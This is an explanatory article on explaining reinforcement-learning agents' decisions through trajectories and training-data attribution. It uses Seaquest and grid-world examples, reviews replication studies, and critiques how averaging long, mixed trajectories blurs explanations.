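# Explaining Reinforcement-Learning Decisions When Long Trajectories Mix Several Behaviours

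## What does it mean to explain an agent's decision by trajectories?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. What the agent learns is usually stored in the weights of a neural network, and nobody can tell from the weights why it did one thing rather than another. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to find the reason. Some of its methods explain an action by identifying the recorded runs, or trajectories, that led the agent to take it. Researchers call these trajectory explanations, though they use the phrase for two different things.

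### A submarine that needs air

The Atari game Seaquest, a standard test case for these methods, can illustrate the basic vocabulary. The Farama Foundation's *Seaquest*, the documentation page for the research version, gives the rules. The player steers a submarine, picks up divers and fires torpedoes at sharks and enemy submarines, which are worth 20 points each at the start. Touching anything except a diver destroys the submarine. Oxygen runs down at a constant rate, and the submarine blows up if it does not surface in time. A player who surfaces with fewer than six divers on board loses one of them. So a competent player searches for divers, fights enemies and periodically surfaces for oxygen.

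At each step the agent receives a *state*, here the picture on the screen (210 by 160 pixels). It picks one of 18 *actions*: moving in any of eight directions, with or without firing, firing on the spot, or doing nothing. The game then returns a *reward*, the points just scored, and a new state. The agent's *policy*, π, is its rule for choosing an action in a given state. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards. An *episode* is a complete run, from the first submarine to the loss of the last.

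Points alone would make a poor guide from one step to the next, because the climb to the surface earns nothing on the way. The agent needs an estimate of what comes later. A *value function* gives the total reward that the agent can expect from a state onwards if it keeps to its policy. The action-value function Q does the same for a state and a first action:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right]$$

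The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, controls how much later rewards count. When the submarine's tank is nearly empty, firing at a shark earns 20 points now but very little afterwards, because the submarine is about to explode. Going up earns nothing now but lets the game continue, so a good estimate of Q is higher for going up than for firing.

An agent can learn all this by playing. It can also learn without playing during training, from recorded games played by people or other agents, which is called *offline reinforcement learning*. The Farama Foundation distributes one such dataset for Seaquest, generated by an expert agent. *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) used 717 Seaquest trajectories from another public collection.

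Explanation is much easier when the dataset is fixed, as it is in offline training. In online training, as *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes, each record changes the policy, and the changed policy collects different records, so an early record influences everything the agent later sees. The paper deals with this by studying one round of training at a time, during which the data don't change. Offline, the data never change, so we can find out what the agent would do without certain records by deleting them, retraining the agent and observing its decisions.

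### Three answers to one question

Suppose the submarine is deep down in the middle of a fight, its tank almost empty, and the agent chooses UP. Why?

It would be reasonable to point at the oxygen gauge on the screen. It would be just as reasonable to point at the old recordings from which the agent learned that an empty tank ends the game, or at the past minute of the current game, which the submarine spent chasing divers along the sea floor. All of these can be true together. They differ in what someone would have to change to get a different action, and a line of notation makes the difference exact:

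$$a_t = \pi_{\theta(D)}\big(s_t(h)\big)$$

Here D is the training data, θ(D) the network weights produced by training on D, h the history of the current run, and s_t(h) the agent's state after that history. Saliency methods alter the state s_t, training-data attribution alters D, and explaining the run means altering, or at least examining, h.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) divides the field similarly, into explanations by the features of the current state, by the learning process and the task, and by the agent's long-term behaviour. It has no separate category for the history of the current run, which may be partly why people so easily confuse that history with the history of training.

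**Saliency.** A saliency map is a heat map over the input that marks which parts of the picture affected the output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, make one by blurring a small patch of the frame around pixel (i, j), feeding the altered frame to the network, and measuring how far the action scores move:

$$S_{\pi}(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \big\rVert^2$$

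I is the original sequence of frames, I′ is the same sequence with the patch blurred in the latest frame, and π_u is the network's scores for the actions before it turns them into probabilities. Repeating this for patches across the frame gives the map. Applying the same procedure to the value estimate gives a second map, which can highlight different parts of the frame.

Such maps can reveal things that watching the agent play would not. In the table-tennis game Pong, Greydanus and colleagues found that their agent, while lining up its winning shot, relied almost entirely on the position of its own paddle and hardly used the ball. They think the agent had overfitted to an opponent whose moves were completely predictable. For the submarine going up for air, we would hope to see a bright patch over the oxygen gauge.

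People sometimes read explanations into saliency maps that the maps don't support. *Explain Your Move* (2019) points out that maps made by perturbing the input often highlight regions that have no bearing on the action taken. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that were based on saliency maps. Only three were backed by further experimental evidence. One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. It is hard to think of an observation that would disprove this. The researchers also tested the popular claim that agents playing the brick-breaking game Breakout learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the wall. If this were true, the highlighted patch should follow the tunnel when it moves. When they moved the tunnel by mirroring the bricks, the patch did not follow it.

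Even a perfect map, though, would cover only what is on the screen. It could show that the gauge mattered, but not why a low gauge makes this agent go up. The agent responds that way because of its training, whereas an untrained network might take any action.

Deshmukh and colleagues use training-data attribution to look for the past trajectories that led an agent to learn what it does. Ideally, they would find the smallest set of trajectories whose removal from the training data would change the agent's action in the state being examined. They can't search for that set directly because 717 trajectories have 2⁷¹⁷ subsets. Instead, they sort the trajectories into groups and retrain the agent once for each group, leaving that group out.

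In one Seaquest example, the agent chooses LEFT, and the method returns recordings in which the submarine turns to face enemies coming from the left. A smaller example, from a grid maze, makes a better case for the approach. The method attributed a move in one cell partly to trajectories that lay well away from that cell. If the attribution is right, examining the current state alone would not have revealed those trajectories.

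Hu and colleagues work with much smaller pieces, records of a single step, and estimate influence from the training gradients instead of retraining. They also distinguish records that made a particular action more likely from records that helped the agent earn more reward. A record can do the first without doing the second. For example, a record of a submarine surfacing with a full tank and two divers might well make UP more likely, but the agent would be learning to lose divers.

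**Explaining the run.** Here the network is finished and training is out of the picture. The question is which moments of a run mattered. Milani and colleagues describe a method called EDGE, which learns which time steps contributed to the final reward of an episode. (It therefore explains how a game turned out, and only indirectly any single action.) They also describe the selection rule of Amir and Amir, whose 2018 method is known as HIGHLIGHTS. It looks for states where the choice of action makes a large difference:

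$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The last chance to surface would score high on this measure, and open water with a full tank would score low. HIGHLIGHTS then shows a person a short clip of the steps around each high-scoring state.

Earlier steps of a run can affect the current action only by changing the state or, if the network has memory, by leaving a trace there. For an agent that sees only the current picture, the long chase along the sea floor affects the choice of UP only because it emptied the tank. Agents with memory are more complicated, and Greydanus and colleagues, whose agents had memory, acknowledge that a map of the latest frame leaves out the memory's influence.

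### The same name for both

Training-data attribution and explanations of a run both show the reader recorded play, and the literature does not consistently distinguish the two. *TREX* (2026), a paper on agents with several objectives, discusses HIGHLIGHTS and the method of Deshmukh and colleagues together as "trajectory based" explanation. It describes HIGHLIGHTS as drawing on the agent's execution, but the survey by Milani and colleagues lists HIGHLIGHTS among methods that summarise what the agent encountered during training.

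*Know your Trajectory* (2025) is harder still to classify. It offers "trajectory-level explanations" by ranking the trajectories in an agent's store of experience, using a measure of state importance that combines Q-values with closeness to the goal. The agent may well have trained on those trajectories, but the ranking picks out good play and doesn't measure which trajectories shaped the policy. According to the paper, the method works best on a mixture of good and bad trajectories and is less useful once a fully trained agent produces trajectories that are nearly all alike.

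The two senses give different results for two agents that have exactly the same policy but were trained on different recordings. An explanation of a run would be the same for both agents, because they would play the same game, but an explanation by training data would have to differ. The term *trajectory attribution* refers only to explanation by training data.

### Sorting recordings by what happens in them

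To attribute a decision to a group of recordings, a method must first group similar recordings together. Comparing the raw data doesn't help much, because two trips to the surface can differ in almost every pixel. Instead, a neural network turns each recording into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, so that similar recordings get similar lists. A clustering algorithm then gathers nearby lists into *clusters*. Deshmukh and colleagues obtained eight clusters for Seaquest this way, and they report "filling in oxygen" as one of the behaviours. People, not the algorithm, supply such labels to describe what the recordings in a cluster have in common.

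The other common tool is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a model to predict the recorded player's action from a state, without using rewards. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, train one such imitator for each behaviour they find in the data. They explain an action by finding the imitator whose prediction is closest to it. This method measures similarity, so if the surfacing imitator also predicts UP, we know that the agent's action resembles surfacing, but not whether the agent learned it from the surfacing recordings.

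### How much of an episode to point at

Suppose an attribution method attributes the action UP to a recorded episode in which the submarine searches for divers, shoots some sharks, goes up for air and starts again. The attribution may be correct, but the person who asked for the explanation has to watch a long recording, most of it searching and shooting, and guess which part explains the action.

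Rishav and colleagues argue that earlier work gives "diluted or ambiguous" explanations because it treats a trajectory as one unit when it holds several behaviours. They found ten clusters in Seaquest recordings, and the labels change within a single episode as the submarine moves left, moves down or fills up with oxygen. Some labels are less specific, with three of the ten clusters called "exploration variety" and another a "transition stage".

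The complaint is slightly unfair to Deshmukh and colleagues, who had already cut their Seaquest recordings into 30-step pieces, partly because their encoder accepts only a limited length of input and partly because this produced better clusters. The "trajectories" in their Seaquest results are therefore fixed-length windows, which end after 30 steps whether or not the submarine has reached the surface.

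Using shorter pieces of a trajectory does not solve the problem either. A single UP step could be the start of a trip for air, a dodge, or the pursuit of a diver, and the step alone may not show which. In the published version of their paper, Rishav and colleagues argue that explanations by single states and by whole trajectories both miss the recurring multi-step patterns that drive an agent's behaviour. Someone has to choose the length of the pieces before using any of these methods, and the recordings don't mark where one behaviour ends and the next begins.

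## How is a decision traced to the trajectories the agent learned from?

In supervised learning, data attribution means finding which separate training examples are responsible for a given output. *TREX* notes that reinforcement-learning data is harder to divide into separate examples, because an agent's decision usually results from sequences of experience. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore attribute decisions to trajectories, by retraining the agent without some of them. They knew of no earlier work on data attribution in reinforcement learning, and several later methods build on theirs.

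In May 2024 a group published a detailed attempt to reproduce the paper. They had the original code for only the simplest of the three test environments and wrote the rest from a description that left out many training details. So when they fail to find an effect, the reason may be their version of the experiment. They also ran several tests that were not in the original paper.

### The recordings

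The simplest environment is a grid-world, a small maze with walls, goal squares and a square of lava. The agent can move up, down, left or right. It gets +1 for reaching a goal, −1 for falling into the lava and −0.1 for any other move, so it does best by taking a short route to a goal. Seaquest is much harder because the agent sees only pictures. In HalfCheetah, the agent has to make a simulated two-legged body run, and each action is six numbers, the torques on the body's hinges.

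| | Grid-world | Seaquest | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded trajectories | 60 | 717 | 1,000 |
| Unit that the method clusters | whole trajectory | 30-step window | 25-step window |
| Encoder | LSTM | decision transformer | trajectory transformer |
| Training algorithm | model-based offline learning | discrete soft actor-critic | soft actor-critic |
| Clusters found | 10 | 8 | 10 |

(A model-based algorithm learns how the environment responds to actions and plans with that knowledge. Soft actor-critic trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate how good they are.)

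Deshmukh and colleagues left only the grid-world runs whole. They cut the others into pieces because they wanted clusters that corresponded to skills, and they chose lengths of 30 steps for Seaquest and 25 for HalfCheetah to suit the encoder and the clustering. In the replicators' version, Seaquest had roughly 24,000 pieces. The paper still calls the pieces "trajectories", so the row about windows is easy to overlook.

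### From recordings to clusters

The method first turns each piece into an embedding. An encoder, a neural network that reads sequences, takes in the observation, action and reward of every step and produces a list of numbers for each of them. A 30-step window therefore produces 90 lists. The method averages them:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{3T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\left(e_{o_k,j} + e_{a_k,j} + e_{r_k,j}\right)$$

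Here T is the number of steps in piece j, and the three e terms are the encoder's outputs for the observation, action and reward at step k. Deshmukh and colleagues took the idea from language processing, where people often represent a sentence by averaging the embeddings of its words. Averaging is a crude way to represent a piece that contains several behaviours, but it gives every piece a list of the same length, which the next stage needs.

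Two of the encoders, the decision transformer and the trajectory transformer, treat reinforcement learning as predicting the next item in a sequence. The researchers used versions of both that others had already trained. For the grid-world, they trained a smaller encoder themselves, an LSTM, which is an older design for reading sequences.

The X-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into clusters. It extends K-means, which places a number of centres chosen in advance, one per cluster, among the points. K-means assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats these two steps until the centres settle. X-means determines the number of clusters itself by splitting clusters in two and keeping a split if it describes the data better.

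In the grid-world, the replicators replaced X-means with DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups densely packed points and doesn't require clusters to be round. This produced fewer clusters, with less overlap between them. They also tried two other encoders, the trajectory transformer and BERT, a language model trained on written text. Neither noticeably improved the results, and the clusters showed similar behaviours even though BERT wasn't built for trajectories. The grid-world is therefore probably too easy to show which encoder is good.

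### Retraining the agent without each cluster

For each cluster, Deshmukh and colleagues train a new agent on all the training data except that cluster. They keep the algorithm, initial weights and other settings the same as for the original agent, so that only the data differ. They call the new agents explanation policies, and they trained 28 of them across the three environments.

To explain a decision, the method checks which action each explanation policy would take in the same state. Suppose the original Seaquest agent goes UP with its tank nearly empty. The agent trained without the surfacing recordings chooses FIRE, the one trained without the recordings of fights at the surface chooses LEFT, and the other six still choose UP. Both removals changed the decision, so the method has to pick one of them.

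It picks the cluster whose removal changed the dataset least. The aim, after all, was to find the smallest set of trajectories that the decision depends on. To measure the change, the method needs an embedding for a whole dataset, which it gets by adding up the embeddings of all the pieces, dividing by a constant M, and converting the result into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i t_i, \qquad \bar{d}_k = \frac{\exp(\bar{s}_k / T_{\text{soft}})}{\sum_l \exp(\bar{s}_l / T_{\text{soft}})}$$

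The constant T_soft controls how sharply the larger numbers stand out. The order of the recordings makes no difference because the formula starts with a sum. The method then uses the Wasserstein distance to compare the embedding of the full dataset with the embedding of each reduced dataset. If you think of each embedding as sand spread over a row of positions, this distance is the least work needed to rearrange the sand from one embedding into the other.

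The whole rule for a state s is

$$K(s) = \arg\max_j\; \text{dist}\big(\pi_{\text{orig}}(s), \pi_j(s)\big), \qquad c(s) = \arg\min_{k \in K(s)} W\big(\bar{d}_{\text{orig}}, \bar{d}_k\big)$$

where π_j is the policy trained without cluster j. The set K(s) contains the clusters whose removal changed the action most, and c(s) is the one among them whose removal changed the data least. The method attributes the decision to c(s).

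A cluster can hold thousands of pieces, so in the experiments the researchers show the reader only three, chosen for their resemblance to the situation being explained. Retraining therefore supports the choice of cluster, but not the choice of these three pieces within it.

### Which half of the rule does the work?

The Seaquest results give some idea of how the rule behaves. The following table lists the clusters in order of data distance, with the labels that Deshmukh and colleagues gave to three of them. The estimated value refers to the total future reward from the start of the game, and the last column gives the share of explained decisions that the method attributed to each cluster.

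| Cluster removed | Estimated value at the start | States where the action changed | Data distance | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.0 | | | |
| 5 (submarine bursts) | 87.3 | 93% | 0.20 | 31% |
| 7 (fighting at the surface) | 89.2 | 92% | 0.31 | 26% |
| 0 | 50.9 | 92% | 0.48 | 11% |
| 4 (filling oxygen) | 58.2 | 90% | 0.55 | 10% |
| 6 | 70.9 | 92% | 0.70 | 10% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 94% | 0.90 | 3% |
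| 1 | 57.6 | 90% | 0.95 | 5% |
| 2 | 66.7 | 92% | 1.00 | 4% |

Whichever cluster is missing, the explanation policy chooses a different action from the original agent in about nine states out of ten, so the change of action barely distinguishes one cluster from another. Two players choosing at random among Seaquest's 18 actions would differ 94% of the time, so it is unclear how much of the change comes from the missing data.

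The data distance, by contrast, predicts the last column almost perfectly. The closer the reduced dataset is to the full one, the more often the method selects the cluster. But this distance depends only on the recordings and the encoder, so it is the same in every state and can't explain why the agent went up in one state and left in another.

Removing cluster 3 lowers the estimated value from 86 to 3, which suggests that the agent learned something essential from those recordings. Yet the method attributes only 3% of decisions to cluster 3, apparently because removing it changes the dataset a great deal. A rule that selects the smallest sufficient change will tend to pass over large or distinctive groups of recordings, even when they are important.

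The method attributes the decision to cluster 5 in 31% of states, but that figure would be about 93% if the distance between two actions were 0 when they were the same and 1 when they differed, because cluster 5 would win every tie it was in. The researchers must have used a finer distance or broken ties in some other way, but the paper specifies only "a metric over the action space". Someone who reimplemented the method from this description could easily get different attributions.

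Deshmukh and colleagues checked the Seaquest results by training agents with a different algorithm, batch-constrained Q-learning. The method again attributed decisions most often to clusters 5 and 7 (32% and 24% of decisions), which they took as a sign that it gives consistent insights across algorithms. But part of the agreement comes from using the same data distances in both sets of results. The figures for how often the action changed are also identical to four decimal places for all eight clusters. Two separately trained sets of agents are very unlikely to produce such a match, so one of the columns is presumably a copying mistake.

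### Do agents get worse without a cluster?

If the clusters contain useful behaviours, an agent trained without one of them should do worse. Deshmukh and colleagues write that the original policy's estimated value matches or exceeds that of the explanation policies in all three environments, but their tables show this only for the grid-world. In Seaquest, the agents trained without cluster 5 or cluster 7 have higher estimates than the original. In HalfCheetah, three of the ten explanation policies do, the highest at 138.8 compared with 131.5 for the original. In the grid-world, the claim holds narrowly. The original's estimate is 0.3061, and eight of the ten others lie between 0.3046 and 0.3057.

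These are estimates, not scores from actual games, which could explain some of the exceptions. An agent that has never seen the submarine burst might overestimate its future score. But this also means that a lower estimate isn't very good evidence of a worse agent.

A different argument for the method does better, at least in HalfCheetah. The researchers asked how bad the new actions look to the original agent:

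$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\big|Q^{\pi_{\text{orig}}}(s, \pi_{\text{orig}}(s)) - Q^{\pi_{\text{orig}}}(s, \pi_j(s))\big|\,\right]$$

The researchers hoped that the explanation policies whose actions differ most from the original agent's would also choose the actions that agent rates as poor. This would mean that the missing recordings had taught the agent to avoid those actions. In HalfCheetah the two measures rise together. The paper reports the same for Seaquest, but the correlation across the eight clusters works out at only about 0.45, and it turns negative without cluster 3.

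The replicators tested the claim about value in five environments. They added two Atari games, Q\*bert and Breakout, though Breakout also appears in the original paper's appendix. Their verdicts on this claim and three others follow.

| Claim | Supported in | Not supported in |
|---|---|---|
| Removing trajectories lowers the estimated value | grid-world, Seaquest, Breakout | HalfCheetah, Q\*bert |
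| Clusters correspond to high-level behaviours | grid-world | Seaquest (one behaviour of three found); HalfCheetah, Breakout, Q\*bert (none found) |
| Distant trajectories influence decisions | grid-world | – |
| People can recognise the attributed trajectories | – | grid-world (similar results, but too few participants) |

The replicators describe this as partial confirmation and call the method's effect "questionable" because it doesn't yet carry over to many environments. Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*, were more positive. They too had code only for the grid-world and rebuilt Seaquest and HalfCheetah themselves, but they conclude that their results affirm the method's effectiveness. They also added a ranking of the trajectories within a cluster, which the original method needs to show people more than a matching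 example. It is unclear why the two reproductions reached different conclusions. Perhaps the results depend on training details that neither team could copy from the original.

### What the clusters contain

An explanation such as "the agent went up because of cluster 4" is useful only if cluster 4 corresponds to a recognisable behaviour. Deshmukh and colleagues illustrate three behaviours per environment. In the grid-world, the agent falls into the lava, reaches the goal in the top right corner, or crosses the middle of the grid to a goal. In HalfCheetah, it takes long forward strides, jumps on its hind leg, or runs with its head down. The researchers call these results promising and leave a closer analysis for later. Most of the clusters in each environment are unlabelled in these illustrations, so we don't know how many would look like a single behaviour to a viewer.

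The replicators tried to check the Seaquest labels by measuring three behaviours in each of their clusters: how long the submarine spent filling its oxygen tank, how often it was destroyed, and how often it fought at the surface. If the labels were right, each measure should have been high in one cluster and low in the rest. Time spent filling the tank was clearly linked to one cluster, but the other two behaviours didn't stand out in any.

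The original labels may still be right. The replicators' clusters looked quite different from the original ones in how they were spread out and how many pieces they held, which the replicators suspect was due to differences in the dataset, the game mode or the averaging. They also thought it would take too long to search for other interpretations. Surfacing for air is about the easiest behaviour in Seaquest to recognise, since the submarine sits at the top of the screen while a gauge fills up. It isn't surprising that this behaviour was the one that was replicated, and the result doesn't tell us much about subtler ones.

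In the grid-world, both X-means and DBSCAN again found all three behaviours. The replicators also noticed that with 60 trajectories, all the trajectories within a cluster had the same length, a pattern that disappeared with 250. At the size of the original experiment, therefore, the clustering may have grouped trajectories partly by length. Length is not the same as behaviour, though the two overlap in a maze, where a short trajectory may well be one in which the agent fell into nearby lava.

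Later researchers have had similar doubts. *Know your Trajectory* sums up the clustering approach and adds that interpreting the clusters "can be a challenge".

### Influence from a distance

In the paper's maze example, the agent goes right from cell (1,1). The paper shows three trajectories from the cluster that the method identified. One passes through the cell, and the other two stay far from it.

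This may sound strange, but it follows from how reinforcement learning works. An agent judges an action by the reward it brings and by the value of the state it leads to:

$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where s′ is the next state. The value of s′ depends on the states after it, and so on all the way to the goal. Suppose that one recording goes from (1,1) to a doorway two moves to the right and then wanders into the lava. Another recording starts in a different part of the maze, passes through the same doorway and reaches a goal three moves later. No recorded run goes from (1,1) to the goal, but the agent can put the two halves together. Ignoring the discount factor, the doorway is worth −0.1 − 0.1 + 1 = 0.8, and setting out from (1,1) is worth 0.2 less, or 0.6. If we delete the second recording, the doorway seems to lead only to lava, and the agent has no reason to go right.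 The deleted recording never passed through (1,1), and with a longer chain of recordings it could lie much further away.

Distant trajectories certainly can influence a decision, but it is less clear whether the ones in the paper did. The method removes a whole cluster at a time, and this cluster included a trajectory that does pass through the cell (1,1). The replicators reran the example and got the same attribution, to a cluster of eight trajectories, though this can take several attempts because the clusters vary from run to run. They found that without the cluster, all four directions in (1,1) became equally good. We would expect this if the removal had deleted every record of what happens in that cell. In that case, the trajectory through (1,1) could explain the change by itself, and the distant ones might have been removed with it only because they resembled it.

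Because one example was weak evidence, the replicators tried to measure the effect in a larger maze, with 11 by 11 cells divided into four rooms, using 250 successful runs and 50 unsuccessful ones. For each state where removing a cluster changed the decision, they calculated the average distance between the state and the attributed trajectories. Most of the averages were above 6. With X-means, no state lay on all of its attributed trajectories.

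They conclude that distant trajectories matter. But I would expect the average distance to be large even if only nearby runs influenced the decision, because a cluster contains many runs spread over the maze, and most of them will be far from any given cell.

Settling this would require deleting only the runs that never cross the cell and checking whether the decision still changes.

### Asking people

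Deshmukh and colleagues also compared the method's attributions with human judgement. They showed ten people who fully understood the grid-world a cell, the agent's action there and four trajectories. Two came from the cluster to which the method attributed the action, one came from a different cluster, and one was random. In the first task, participants chose the trajectory that best explained the action. Averaged over three such studies, they chose one of the two attributed trajectories 70% of the time. In the second task, they could mark every trajectory that seemed relevant. Nine of the ten marked one of the attributed trajectories, but they marked the other about as often as a random one.

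The replicators repeated the study with 20 people and two cells. About 72.5% of the answers to the first question named an attributed trajectory, and people correctly identified all of them in about 63% of cases. This is close to the original result, but the replicators did not count the claim as confirmed because even 20 people is a small sample.

In the first task, two of the four options count as correct, so random guessing would succeed half the time and 70% is a modest result. The more serious problem is that Deshmukh and colleagues interpret the results in a way that supports the method whether people agree with it or not. They take the agreement as a sign that the attributions make sense, and the remaining 30% as a sign that people misjudge what drives the agent and need a tool to identify it. The study can show whether people find the explanations plausible, but not whether the explanations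 are correct.

Explanations are also easier to make plausible in a maze than elsewhere, because anyone can see at a glance where a path leads. Feng and colleagues expanded the human study as well, and their results suggest that people find the explanations harder to interpret in more complex environments.

### One cluster per decision

The replicators' main criticism is that the design attributes each decision to exactly one cluster. They think it should be able to attribute a decision to several.

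The method never tries removing two clusters together, so it can miss recordings that a decision depends on. Suppose that two clusters both contain good examples of surfacing, one with the submarine coming up from the left of the screen and one from the right. If we remove either cluster, the agent can still learn to surface from the other, and it still chooses UP. Its decision would change only if we removed both. The method also gives an incomplete explanation when a decision requires two lessons, for instance that an empty tank is fatal and that air is at the surface. Removing the cluster that teaches either lesson changes the action, but the method reports only the cluster with the smaller data distance.

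The rule, as published, also has no way to attribute a decision to none of the clusters. If every explanation policy chooses the same action as the original policy, all the clusters tie at a distance of zero, and the rule picks the one whose removal changes the data least. This could happen often in the grid-world, where none of the explanation policies differed from the original in more than about 14% of states. A practical version would first need to check that removing at least one of the clusters changed the decision.

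One way around the first problem is to sample random subsets of the trajectories instead of removing one cluster at a time, as *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) does. Some of those subsets will leave out both of two trajectories that teach the same thing. The paper writes each subset as a list of ones and zeros showing which trajectories it includes. But it uses the subsets to estimate how much each trajectory contributes to the policy's overall performance, so its results don't explain why an agent chose a particular action.

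Hu and colleagues applied data attribution to online training, which Deshmukh and colleagues had named as their next step. Rishav and colleagues kept the idea of grouping recorded play by behaviour but attributed actions to behavioural segments instead of long trajectories.

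## Why does a long, mixed trajectory blur the explanation?

Even when an attribution method finds the right recording, and the agent would have acted differently without it, the explanation can be vague for four separate reasons. Averaging hides short behaviours. Deleting a recording deletes everything in it. The method selects only one cluster, even when a decision has several sources. And someone given a long recording as an explanation must guess which part of it matters. Cutting trajectories into shorter pieces helps with some of these problems much more than with others.

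### Averaging a made-up episode

The following episode is fictional, and much tidier than real play. A submarine patrols for 50 steps, then fights for 35, then surfaces for 15. We also have a perfect encoder, which gives each patrol step the embedding (1, 0, 0), each fighting step (0, 1, 0) and each surfacing step (0, 0, 1). The average over the 100 steps is

$$\bar{e} = \frac{50\,(1,0,0) + 35\,(0,1,0) + 15\,(0,0,1)}{100} = (0.50,\ 0.35,\ 0.15)$$

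Suppose that the clustering algorithm has one centre at (0.6, 0.4, 0), surrounded by episodes that never surface, and another at (0, 0, 1), which is pure surfacing. The episode's distances from the two centres are

$$\sqrt{0.10^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.15^2} \approx 0.19 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{0.50^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.85^2} \approx 1.05$$

so the algorithm puts it with the episodes that never surface. The encoder recognised all 15 surfacing steps, and the average then buried them.

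The same thing happens to any short behaviour. If b is its embedding, r the average of everything else in the episode and p the behaviour's share of the steps, then

$$\bar{e} = r + p\,(b - r)$$

Surfacing takes up 15% of the episode, so it moves the average 15% of the way towards pure surfacing. With these two centres, surfacing would have to take up about half of the episode to change the grouping.

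A long trajectory dilutes events that happen only once, but not behaviour that recurs regularly. Judging by the number of pieces the replicators obtained, an average Seaquest recording had about 1,000 steps, so a lucky 15-step escape would account for 1.5% of the average. A submarine that surfaces for 15 steps in every 100 would still spend 15% of those 1,000 steps surfacing.

The example's choice of centres is a little unfair. If many episodes contain the same mixture, the algorithm may place a centre near (0.50, 0.35, 0.15), and the episode will fit that cluster well. This is quite likely in Seaquest, where every submarine that survives for long has to surface. But the cluster then contains patrols, fights and surfacing, so attributing a decision to it tells us very little.

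### The order of events

An average also discards the order of the steps. Suppose one submarine fights and then surfaces with an empty tank, while another surfaces with a full tank and then fights until it runs out of air. If the step counts match, the two trajectories have the same average.

Ge, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *On Learning Informative Trajectory Embeddings for Imitation, Classification and Regression*. They wanted an embedding of a whole trajectory good enough to reproduce its behaviour. They first used an existing algorithm to identify the skill, a short recurring piece of behaviour, in use at each step. They then compared two ways of combining the skills, a plain average and a transformer. The transformer, a type of network, read the skills in sequence, along with signals for where each new skill began.

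To compare them, the researchers recorded a simulated two-legged walker at three skill levels. They then trained policies to act according to the embeddings and checked whether each policy earned as much reward as the runs it imitated.

| Average total reward | Low ability | Medium | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded runs | 3,064 | 4,360 | 5,912 |
| Imitation from averaged skills | 1,058 | 776 | 797 |
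| Imitation from ordered skills | 2,046 | 3,783 | 5,053 |

With averaged skills, the imitations were about equally bad at all three levels. With ordered skills, they still fell short and their scores varied widely, but the expert runs produced better imitations than the poor runs did.

Averaging doesn't always ruin an embedding. The better encoder also averages, but only after the transformer has read the whole sequence, so the numbers it averages already carry some information about order. Deshmukh and colleagues average a transformer's outputs too, so their embeddings may keep more than my perfect encoder with its plain average does. But Ge and colleagues trained their encoder, averaging included, to reproduce the recorded actions. For Seaquest and HalfCheetah, Deshmukh and colleagues used ready-made transformers that weren't trained with averaging.

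Embeddings can sort recordings into neat clusters and still lack much of the behaviour those recordings contain. Ge and colleagues also tested a version of their encoder that replaced the skill-finding algorithm with a simple network. A classifier using the resulting embeddings still distinguished the three ability levels with 100% accuracy, but policies that used them for imitation missed the target reward by 19% to 45%, depending on the simulated body, compared with 1% to 13% for the full version.

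### Deleting 100 steps to learn about 15

If we retrain the agent without the made-up episode and it no longer surfaces when its tank is low, something in those 100 steps mattered, but 85 of them had nothing to do with surfacing.

The other 15 may not have made the difference. The agent compares the values of its actions, so UP can lose its lead because its own value falls or because another action's value rises. Suppose the agent values UP at 60 and FIRE at 50. If the fight in the deleted episode went badly, deleting it leaves less evidence against fighting, and the agent's estimate for FIRE might rise to 65. The agent would then fire instead of surfacing, although what it learned about oxygen hasn't changed.

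Deleting the episode may also change what the agent does when a shark approaches with the tank full. The method could then give the same episode as the explanation for both decisions, which would not show why the agent surfaces in one case and turns left in the other.

To separate the possibilities, we could delete only the surfacing steps, then only the fight, and compare the results. (Taking steps out of the middle of an episode has side effects of its own, because the agent learns the value of early steps from what follows them.)

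### One cluster for a decision with two sources

A submarine that is low on air and has a shark approaching from below has two good reasons to go up. A sensible explanation might attribute the decision mostly to recordings of surfacing and partly to recordings of dodging. The rule that Deshmukh and colleagues use returns only one cluster of recordings and doesn't report how close the other clusters came to being chosen.

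In the grid-world, removing the cluster labelled "falling into lava" changed the agent's action in 14% of states, and no other removal changed more. Yet the method attributed no decisions to that cluster, probably because its data distance was the second largest of the ten, which makes it lose almost every tie. All the attributions went to three other clusters, in shares of exactly 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8. These shares suggest that the researchers may have explained as few as eight decisions, so chance could have played a part.

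In one example in the paper's appendix, the agent decides to go down from cell (3,5), and the method explains the decision by a run that ends in lava. That run was presumably in one of the other clusters, so what the agent learned about lava came from at least two clusters, and the method could identify only one at a time.

In HalfCheetah the actions are torques, which can differ by any amount, so exact ties are rare. Each decision is attributed to the cluster whose removal changes the torques most, even if the margin is small. The attributions are spread over all ten clusters, with no cluster receiving more than about 20%. Some of those decisions may have had one clear source and others several nearly equal ones, but the explanation looks the same either way.

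### What the viewer has to work out

Even a correct attribution to a single recording leaves the reader to find the relevant steps within it. In the made-up episode, only the last 15 of the 100 steps are relevant to why the agent surfaces.

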